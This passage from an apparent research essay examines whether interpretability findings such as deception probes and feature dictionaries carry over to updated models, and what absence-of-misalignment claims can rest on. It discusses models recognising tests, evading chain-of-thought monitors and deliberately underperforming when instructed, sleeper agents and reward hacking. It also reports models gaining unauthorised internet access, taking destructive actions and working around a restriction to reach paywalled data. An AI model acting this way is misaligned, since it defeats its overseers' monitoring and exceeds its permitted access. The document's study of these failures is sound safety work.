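The threshold disappeared when the training data changed. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models tested were significantly misaligned, though larger models were still affected more (a correlation of 0.90). Some of this misalignment is the behaviour the models had learned in training, because the test included questions about safety and harm. But Haseeb and Tahir also found misaligned answers in a model with only 3 billion parameters after similar training. A small model may therefore show a hazard after one kind of training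 even if it showed none after another.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

The most direct evidence that evaluation awareness affects safety findings comes from an experiment in which researchers suppressed directions for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) gives the results for several sets of scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting incriminating files without leaving a record.

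| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 temptations to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions, so the effect is unlikely to come from strong disturbance alone. The highest figure comes from the most effective of many directions, and most of the others produced rates of 1% to 5% or zero. Anthropic also could not rule out that the suppression impaired the model's reasoning in some cases, or that some directions mixed awareness of testing with ethical behaviour.

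Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it is also better aligned than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. The research scenarios best support the claim of better alignment, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in them far more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, even when Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested was suppressed. However, the suppression may have been incomplete, and if so, awareness contributes more to the good behaviour than was measured.

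When researchers ran the same experiment on an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing its representations of situations as suspicious had a stronger effect, and misaligned actions sometimes became more common than in Sonnet 4. A measurement from that snapshot would therefore have overstated the effect in the released model. During training, a feature for fake or suspicious content also became more active on the first set of scenarios.

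Later models also recognise tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent real situations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

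In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that researchers could not have studied such behaviour a year earlier because models were not capable enough. Even a thorough study of those earlier models could not have revealed how Sonnet 4.5 would respond to a test.

### Reasoning that becomes harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can also check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. It is an output, not an internal structure, but it provides a recent example of a safety property weakening from one model to the next.

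OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra is less likely to include such information and better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

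OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised these flags relied on the chain of thought, lower monitorability might explain some of the drop. Even if the improvement is entirely real, a team that used the share of misbehaviour the monitor caught in Sol to estimate the share it catches in Astra would overestimate it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

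Reasoning can also happen entirely outside the text. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra had alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next token. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further until no human could follow a model's reasoning, though they were not necessarily worried that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

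Such a change would make structural findings more valuable but harder to carry over. Developers would rely more on activations because the text would reveal less. But it would be unclear how to apply a probe trained on layer 20 of an ordinary transformer to a model that runs layer 20 four times, since the activations might mean something different on each pass. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result. Training a separate probe for each pass and comparing the probes would test it.

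### Probes after a model update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) directly measured how probes perform after ordinary updates. Duan trained probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse; none was designed to detect deception. Some updates only compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely, while others fine-tuned it with a small adapter.

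| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 54% | 14% |

The probes for personal data were the most fragile. Across all updates, including compression, 57% of them lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the probes for requests the model should refuse. Compression caused hardly any of these losses, so the share for personal data must be above 80% among fine-tuned models alone.

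Small drops in AUROC can hide larger practical losses. For high-stakes situations, the typical drop in AUROC was only 0.014. But when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless cases raised an alarm, the share of target cases that the typical probe caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

Duan's 2,520 cases include several layers and repeated probe training for each update, so they are much less varied than 2,520 separate updates would be. The fine-tuning results come from only four adapters for each of the two models. They are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can break a probe, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often this happens in other models.

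These results seem to conflict with Tsatsos's, whose probes kept their AUROC after distillation, a much heavier form of training. But Duan trained his most stable probes, which detect requests the model should refuse, on the same collection of prompts that Tsatsos used. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap most, and stability may depend largely on what the probe detects.

Even Tsatsos's probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models. Tsatsos found that they flagged 38% to 68% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, up from 29% to 42% on the base models. After an update, a probe can rank prompts as well as before but raise many more false alarms because all the scores have shifted.

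### Moved or erased

When a probe stops working after a model is updated, the information it read may still be in the model. Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also repaired the old probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe could read the translated activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

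Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern in small models still in training. Probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had also stretched or shifted in other ways.

A team could use such a map to keep its deception probe working after each update, but it would have to assume that activations during deception had moved in the same way as activations on the prompts used to fit the map. Neither study tested this for deception. The team would also need both versions of the model, and the map can recover only what the new version still represents.

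A failing probe doesn't show that the model has adopted a new mechanism. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained on activations under an original prompt had accuracy scores of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt (1 is perfect), but only 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to a task. Padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly, so much of the drop could come from the longer input. A team whose probe fails after an update needs a comparison like this before concluding that the model works differently. Training a model against a detector can also make that detector uninformative, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) illustrates.

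Further training can eventually erase representations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, much as a sentence can have several wordings. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions, but still treated them as equivalent to the permitted ones when processing text. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

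Luo and colleagues explain the difference by how the weights move. The training text pushes the model steadily away from producing the deleted expansions. Once the model has stopped producing them, the remaining updates are mostly noise, and the weights wander. If each update moves the weights by a small distance η, covering a distance *d* takes about

steady push: *d* / η updates

random wandering: (*d* / η)² updates

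For example, with *d* = 1 and η = 0.01, the steady push takes 100 updates and random wandering takes about 10,000. Halving η doubles the first number and quadruples the second. In the experiments, the two kinds of forgetting depended on the size of the updates in just this way. Behaviour also changed before representations in a model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

This slow forgetting is compatible with how quickly Duan's and Dingeto's probes failed. Luo and colleagues compared two inputs in the same version of the model, so their measure would not change if both representations moved together. But a probe trained on an earlier version would fail, because it relies on the activations staying where they were.

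Training the successor to stop lying may therefore suppress the lies while leaving the representation of deception intact. A refitted deception probe could still work, but the mechanism that produced the lies might also survive. After much more training, the representation itself could fade, and a good result from an earlier version would no longer be a reason to expect refitting to work.

### What stays in place

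Fine-tuning often leaves a model's existing mechanisms intact, and Tsatsos describes two studies from 2024 that support this. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple artificial tasks added a thin layer on top of existing abilities instead of rebuilding them. Prakash and colleagues studied how a model keeps track of which object has which property, and found that the same components did the same job after fine-tuning, but more strongly.

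Sparse autoencoders can also keep working after a model is fine-tuned. Kissane and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 98.85% of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. With a small Gemma model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

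Basic mechanisms are probably more stable than safety-relevant ones. Further training on almost any text tends to correct damage to the mechanisms for copying repeated sequences or tracking which object is which, because the model still needs them. By contrast, developers deliberately change refusal behavior after the main training. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which the way a model computed refusal depended on the method of this later training, and some methods produced a distinct mechanism. A finding about refusal in one chat model may therefore be false of another built on the same base model.

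But safety relevance alone doesn't make a representation unstable. Under distillation, the direction Tsatsos studied for harmful requests rotated about as much as 38 comparison directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Duan's probes for requests that a model should refuse still worked well even after safety fine-tuning, whereas those for personal data did badly. He suggests that narrow properties, such as whether a text contains a phone number, may depend on directions where activations vary little, and that training can easily shift these directions. Representations of broad properties like harmfulness may be harder to shift. His experiments did not test this explanation, and some of his fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal data.

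Luo and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that a representation lasts as long as the training data continue to require it. If so, the effect of the April update on the deception probe would depend partly on whether the customer-service conversations required the model to recognise or produce deception. If none did, that training would not maintain the representation, and whether it faded would depend on how long the training lasted and how large the weight updates were.

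## Claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent

The fifth premise is that nothing else in the target produces the hazard. Suppose the team's refitted deception probe keeps working through every update and flags nothing in the successor's first month of use. That result is evidence only about the kinds of deception the probe detects, so the claim that the successor has no mechanism for deception needs more support.

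Researchers need only one example to warn that a dangerous mechanism is present, and even an unreliable detector can find it, because they can then confirm it by other means. To claim that the mechanism is absent, they need a complete search with a detector that works on the target system, since they have no example to confirm.

An empty search is still evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the mechanism if it was there. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain mechanism. If its search would find the mechanism 80% of the time, an empty result lowers the chance to

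(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.08.

### What a clean record can show

Similar reasoning applies to how often a model misbehaves. If misbehaviour occurs at a rate *p*, the probability that *n* independent samples contain none of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

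(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A million clean samples are consistent with a rate of up to 3 in a million. Over a billion uses, that is up to 3,000 events. Whether this is acceptable depends on the event, since 3,000 white lies matter much less than 3,000 acts of sabotage. A team would need 3 billion clean samples to show that the rate is below one in a billion.

The calculation assumes that the detector would have caught every case. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to 3 / (*s* × *n*). For a million clean samples, that gives:

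| Share of cases the detector catches | Highest rate | Events in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| Half | 6 in a million | 6,000 |
| 2% | 150 in a million | 150,000 |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

The 2% is the share of spontaneous lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The last row applies to any detector that nobody has tested on real cases in the target. Such a detector might catch nearly everything or nothing, and a clean record doesn't show which.

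"No detections" usually means that reviewers checked the alarms and dismissed them. A probe that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless samples produces about 10,000 false alarms per million. If the probe catches half of the real cases and reviewers recognise 80% of those, together they identify 40% of real cases, and the limit becomes 7,500 events in a billion uses.

The samples must also resemble deployment. A million prompts dated 2023 would have revealed nothing wrong with Anthropic's sleeper agents. Even a small gap in coverage can hide many failures. If the team never tested long tasks, and these make up 1% of deployment, misbehaviour in all of them would mean 10 million failures in a billion uses. The model may also recognise the samples as tests (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

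### What a feature dictionary leaves out

Structural findings can have this problem too. A dormant mechanism still has to exist somewhere in the network, but most of the tools covered here read activations, which show only what the network computes on the inputs it receives, so the mechanism may not show up in them.

Sparse autoencoders, which come closest to a general inventory of what a model represents, also miss part of each activation:

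activation = sum of active dictionary entries + reconstruction error

Monitoring the dictionary entries covers only the first term. The model also computes with the error term, so this monitoring would miss a mechanism that works through the error.

A small average reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder has captured rare features, because ordinary text dominates the average. A claim that a network has no mechanism for sabotage has to cover those rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and is as large as a typical activation when it appears. An autoencoder that misses it completely loses about 0.0001% of its reconstruction score. Training therefore creates almost no pressure to include the feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the score would not reveal the omission.

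A team can test whether the reconstruction error contains something a bad behaviour needs by replacing a model organism's activations with the reconstruction alone. If the behaviour stops while the model otherwise works normally, the error probably did contain something it needs. If the behaviour continues, the dictionary entries carry enough to produce it. Neither result settles what the error contains in another model.

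### A safety case built on features

The most detailed attempt to build an absence claim on interpretability is a sketch that Anthropic published in 2024, along with two others that rely on other methods. Roger Grosse, a researcher at the company, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer whose model might be capable of causing a catastrophe. The developer also can't rule out that the model could sabotage its work, behave differently in tests or undermine its oversight. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Grosse assumes that the experiments turn out well. The argument runs as follows:

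1. The developer trains feature dictionaries for every layer. It looks for features related to sabotage by having a weaker, trusted model label them all, and by seeing which ones activate when the model is told or pushed to misbehave.
2. Researchers sort these into features of moderate concern, such as deception, and features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Features of high concern must almost never activate in harmless use.
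3. The developer monitors both kinds in deployment. A feature of high concern ends the session. If such features activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
4. To check for behaviour that depends on being tested, researchers tell the model either that it is in a test or that nobody is watching. They steer features related to truth so that it believes them. The model behaves equally well in both cases.
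5. The developer never uses the features in training, so the model has no incentive to keep them inactive.
6. Researchers try the method on three model organisms that represent the most plausible forms of misalignment. Features of concern activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents the misbehaviour.
7. The developer trains the dictionaries on enough text to capture even a feature that the model learned from very few examples.
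8. One team builds misaligned models that could plausibly arise in training, and another, which doesn't know how they were made, tries to catch them with the whole procedure. It catches them all.

Steps 6 and 7 provide most of the support for the fifth premise. Step 6 has two versions. In the first, researchers find the features in a base model and test the same features in organisms derived from it, which assumes that later training leaves them intact. In the second, they repeat the whole search on each organism, which takes more work but assumes only that the procedure carries over. The earlier evidence on seeds and fine-tuning favours the second version.

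Step 7 is meant to show that the dictionary is complete enough. Suppose experiments show that an attacker needs 500 examples in the training data to plant a reliable backdoor, and that an autoencoder needs to see a feature 100 times to learn it (both figures are invented). A fifth of the training data would contain about 100 of the 500 examples, so training the autoencoder on that fifth should be enough. Grosse expects misalignment that arises naturally to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, which would make it easier to capture. That may be true of misalignment learned from text, but Wu and Tang's reward hackers had no examples of cheating to learn from, so counting examples would not have helped.

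Grosse lists the assumptions that could fail:

- Features of high concern may not exist in a usable form. A feature for harmful intent would probably activate when the model writes about Voldemort.
- A consistent set of features may not explain the model's reasoning well, or the representations may change over a long conversation.
- Steering may produce such unusual activations that the model notices, or fail to convince it.
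- Ruling out missing features may take an impractical amount of data.
- Real misalignment may work differently from the misalignment in the organisms.
- Nobody knows how many wins in the final game are enough, and repeated rounds could fit the method too closely to the organisms.
- Privacy agreements may prevent researchers from reading the conversations that raise an alarm.

Anthropic thinks none of its three sketches fully succeeds, and later evidence has weakened parts of this one. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most labelled deception features were inactive while a model lied. Szablewski and colleagues found that how readable an organism is depends on how researchers trained it, so three organisms are a small sample from a varied population. The sketch still sets out what a developer would have to demonstrate, and a supervised probe could replace the dictionary in much the same argument.

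### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who led the best-known work on deception probes, asked how the developer would find the features of high concern. These features, by definition, almost never activate in harmless use, but an autoencoder learns only features that appear in its data, and labelling a feature usually requires examples of it activating.

He considered several ways round this. The developer could learn the features from the base model, before safety training, or from the model's activations as it reads accounts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write. The developer could also instruct the model to misbehave, but this probably isn't sufficient, because a safe model should refuse catastrophic instructions. Perturbing the activations might produce the behaviour, but a dictionary learned from perturbed activations may not fit the unperturbed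 model.

All of these rely on a feature found in one setting also activating when the model misbehaves in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought a developer could collect enough evidence to consider that likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. The problem is easier for features of moderate concern, such as deception. A model can safely lie when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might activate when it gives false assurances about code with a hidden flaw. Results on deception probes support his call for researchers to test this transfer, since probes trained on role-play sometimes ranked other lies below honest answers.

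Realistic model organisms would help, but making a model that schemes realistically is difficult, although poisoning the training data is feasible. A developer could wait for the first model that schemes against it and study that one, which Goldowsky-Dill called a risky game. Grosse agreed that finding the features was an open problem. He suggested combining them, so that the alarm sounds only if a feature for harmful intent is active and a feature for attributing thoughts to a fictional character is not. This would reduce false alarms about Voldemort, but a model that treated its own sabotage as part of a story would not trigger the alarm.

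### Nanda's case for a layered defence

In 2025, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, though he had previously believed it would. He criticised the argument that a sufficiently capable deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder, so only interpretability can reveal whether it is safe.

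Nanda accepts the first half but thinks the conclusion applies a lower standard to interpretability than to behavioural tests. Besides facing technical obstacles, researchers cannot prove a negative. They can collect evidence for or against a particular deceptive mechanism, but they can't tell whether they have missed one, or whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. By "reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be that confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

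One reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid the problem of the missing 1% by running only the part they understood and leaving out whatever might hide in the rest. Others replied that existing explanations address only small parts of a model and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Even a reconstruction that works can carry information its labels omit, for instance in the exact strength of each feature. The proposal would let a developer build a model without the unexplained parts, instead of only claiming that they contain no dangerous mechanism, but it requires a far more complete understanding than anyone has.

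Nanda's conclusion is a prediction about research by humans, and he says he cannot predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems doing research might discover. He also thinks no current approach, whether it studies a model's internals or its behaviour, offers high reliability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

He would still keep interpretability as one layer of defence, because it may catch cases that other methods miss. Other layers could include reading the chain of thought, editing it so that the model concludes it is not being tested, and setting traps in which a deceptive model might reveal itself. Interpretability could also improve these methods. A method that fails on superintelligence can still be useful on earlier, less capable systems that might help with safety research.

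An extra layer of monitoring helps less if it misses the same cases as the other layers. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 20% of lies and a probe misses 50%. If their misses are independent, 10% of lies get past both, half as many as get past the transcript monitor alone. If the probe catches nothing that the monitor missed, 20% still get past. The subtle lies that Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes missed are discouraging because transcript monitors may miss them too. A team should measure a probe on the cases its other monitors miss, as well as on lies in general.

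### What behavioural tests cannot settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, start from the same problem but want regulators to make more use of internal evidence. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that many call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Independent evaluators mostly have access only to a model's outputs, and a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same outputs as one that has no such objective. (They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts, and some of their ratings depend on judgement.)

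They consider behavioural tests sufficient to show that a capability is present or to set limits on bias, but not to show that deception or hidden objectives are absent. In their view, showing absence requires internal evidence, which is not yet mature enough to be sufficient by itself.

Proponents of narrow internal checks cite two results as evidence that such checks are feasible. In a blind exercise to uncover a model's hidden objective, teams with interpretability tools did considerably better than a team without access to the model's data. Deception probes have also scored highly in realistic scenarios. Both results are evidence that researchers can find a mechanism that is present, but not that they can confirm one is absent.

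Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer makes a specific claim, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. An independent body then tries to reproduce three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises the relevant prompts, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples held back from training
- an experiment in which disabling certain components reduces refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations
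- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

The evaluators work on secure hardware that keeps the weights confidential, within a computing budget fixed in advance, such as one day on a single high-end chip. They publish the result even if they fail to reproduce the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu consider this feasible now for probes and smaller experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for a full analysis of models above 400 billion.

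The pilot would be useful, but it covers only claims that evaluators can test on a set of examples, such as that a model refuses a certain kind of request. That excludes the claims that motivate the pilot, such as "The model has no hidden objective." A good AUROC on held-out examples also doesn't establish that a probe works elsewhere, as Kumar's near-perfect probes showed. The third test could fail a model that refuses reliably, because later training may draw on representations that were already there.

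The paper answers five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Better behavioural tests and safety cases are enough, as in aviation | Aviation's failure modes are better understood, and physics limits the conditions that aircraft face |
| Interpretability is too immature | The pilot is therefore voluntary, and narrow results are already possible |
| Internal evidence may be just as fragile | Three independent kinds of evidence are harder to get wrong together |
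| The real problem is access | Current access yields mostly behavioural evidence, and features would overlap even with full access |
| Developers should limit what a model can do, whether or not it is misaligned | This answers a different question from whether the model has a given property |

Seth and Sankarapu consider the third objection the strongest. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the three kinds of evidence can share a weakness if they are all collected on the same sort of prompt. They accept that the pilot may fail. If it does, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims rather than accept weaker evidence. They would also revise their view if behavioural tests began to routinely detect hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence proved no better at distinguishing safe models from misaligned ones.

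Seth and Sankarapu disagree with Nanda less than it seems. All three hold that behavioural tests cannot prove the absence of deception and that interpretability can't do so today. Nanda concludes that developers should combine imperfect methods, and Seth and Sankarapu conclude that regulators should stop treating one of those methods as proof. These recommendations are compatible, since a developer could combine the methods without treating that one as proof.

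### What assurance practice asks for

Engineers in other industries rarely claim that a hazard is absent. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares how such industries use safety cases with how AI safety researchers do. It objects that the AI versions mostly treat a system as safe to deploy because its developer found no problems just before deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety.

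In their account, a safety case covers a system from early development until its owners retire it. Developers list the hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less harmful. Some risk remains, and a named person or organisation has to accept it or pay for further measures. British practice requires this risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

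In the running example, this would mean replacing the claim "the successor cannot deceive anyone" with the listed hazard "the successor might deceive people through a mechanism the probe does not read." The team would record what it did during training to address this hazard, how it limits the harm a deceptive answer can do, who monitors the model after release, and who accepted the remaining risk. The probe would be one piece of evidence, and the safety case would not depend on it having found every mechanism for deception.

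The approach has two problems when applied to AI. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe can dominate an ordinary risk calculation, because the harm is so large. Development decisions are also weaker evidence about a neural network than about an engine, because developers choose the training process but not the mechanisms it produces.

### What developers do now

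Developers' recent documents combine new measurements of each model with conclusions carried over from earlier models. Anthropic used white-box techniques, which read a model's activations, to look for signs of concerning behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7, as it had done for Mythos Preview. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reused an earlier procedure to take new measurements of how well the model's internal representations separate tests from real use.

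Some of these readings support claims that something is present. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking these actions, that they are transgressive. The claim doesn't require a complete search, because the actions are already on record. It does depend on the tools having identified awareness correctly, and the results of Karvonen and colleagues are a reason to run an experiment before concluding that this awareness affected the model's actions.

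Overall conclusions about risk rely more on earlier models. In July 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes new tests of the model but cites an August risk report for the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". That report has a coverage date of 15 July, more than two months before the release of Opus 5.5, and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model.

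The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely in the models it covers. This is one of the most explicit absence claims by any developer. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the training process, and the alignment assessment. Evidence from activations is mainly part of the alignment assessment. The argument from earlier models also appears under its own heading in the February edition and in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview.

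The other arguments depend on the August report's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Models with such capabilities could misbehave without leaving the evidence that those arguments assume Anthropic would see. In the 3/*n* calculation, this claim concerns the share of cases the detector catches. Anthropic lists the possibility that the claim is wrong among the report's limitations. The other limitations are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

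These are the right weaknesses to name, but naming them doesn't show how much each should lower confidence. Outside review can help with that. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

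The scope of an assessment also matters. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company assesses severe risks from the covered models it releases. It assesses such risks from models it uses internally only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. A reassuring conclusion about released models would be little evidence about an internal model outside that scope. The threats of sabotage and undermined oversight that Grosse describes arise mainly in internal use.

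A search can miss something even when nobody is hiding it. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. But the AI agent it used for the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. The transcripts were in the company's own records and the behaviour left a visible trail, whereas a search for an unknown mechanism inside a network has neither advantage.

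Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives further examples of unintended behaviour, such as a model working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic plans to release such reports more often, alongside the system card for each model and a risk report every three to six months. It describes the real-world impact as minimal in the cases "identified to date", which does not cover any cases it has yet to find.
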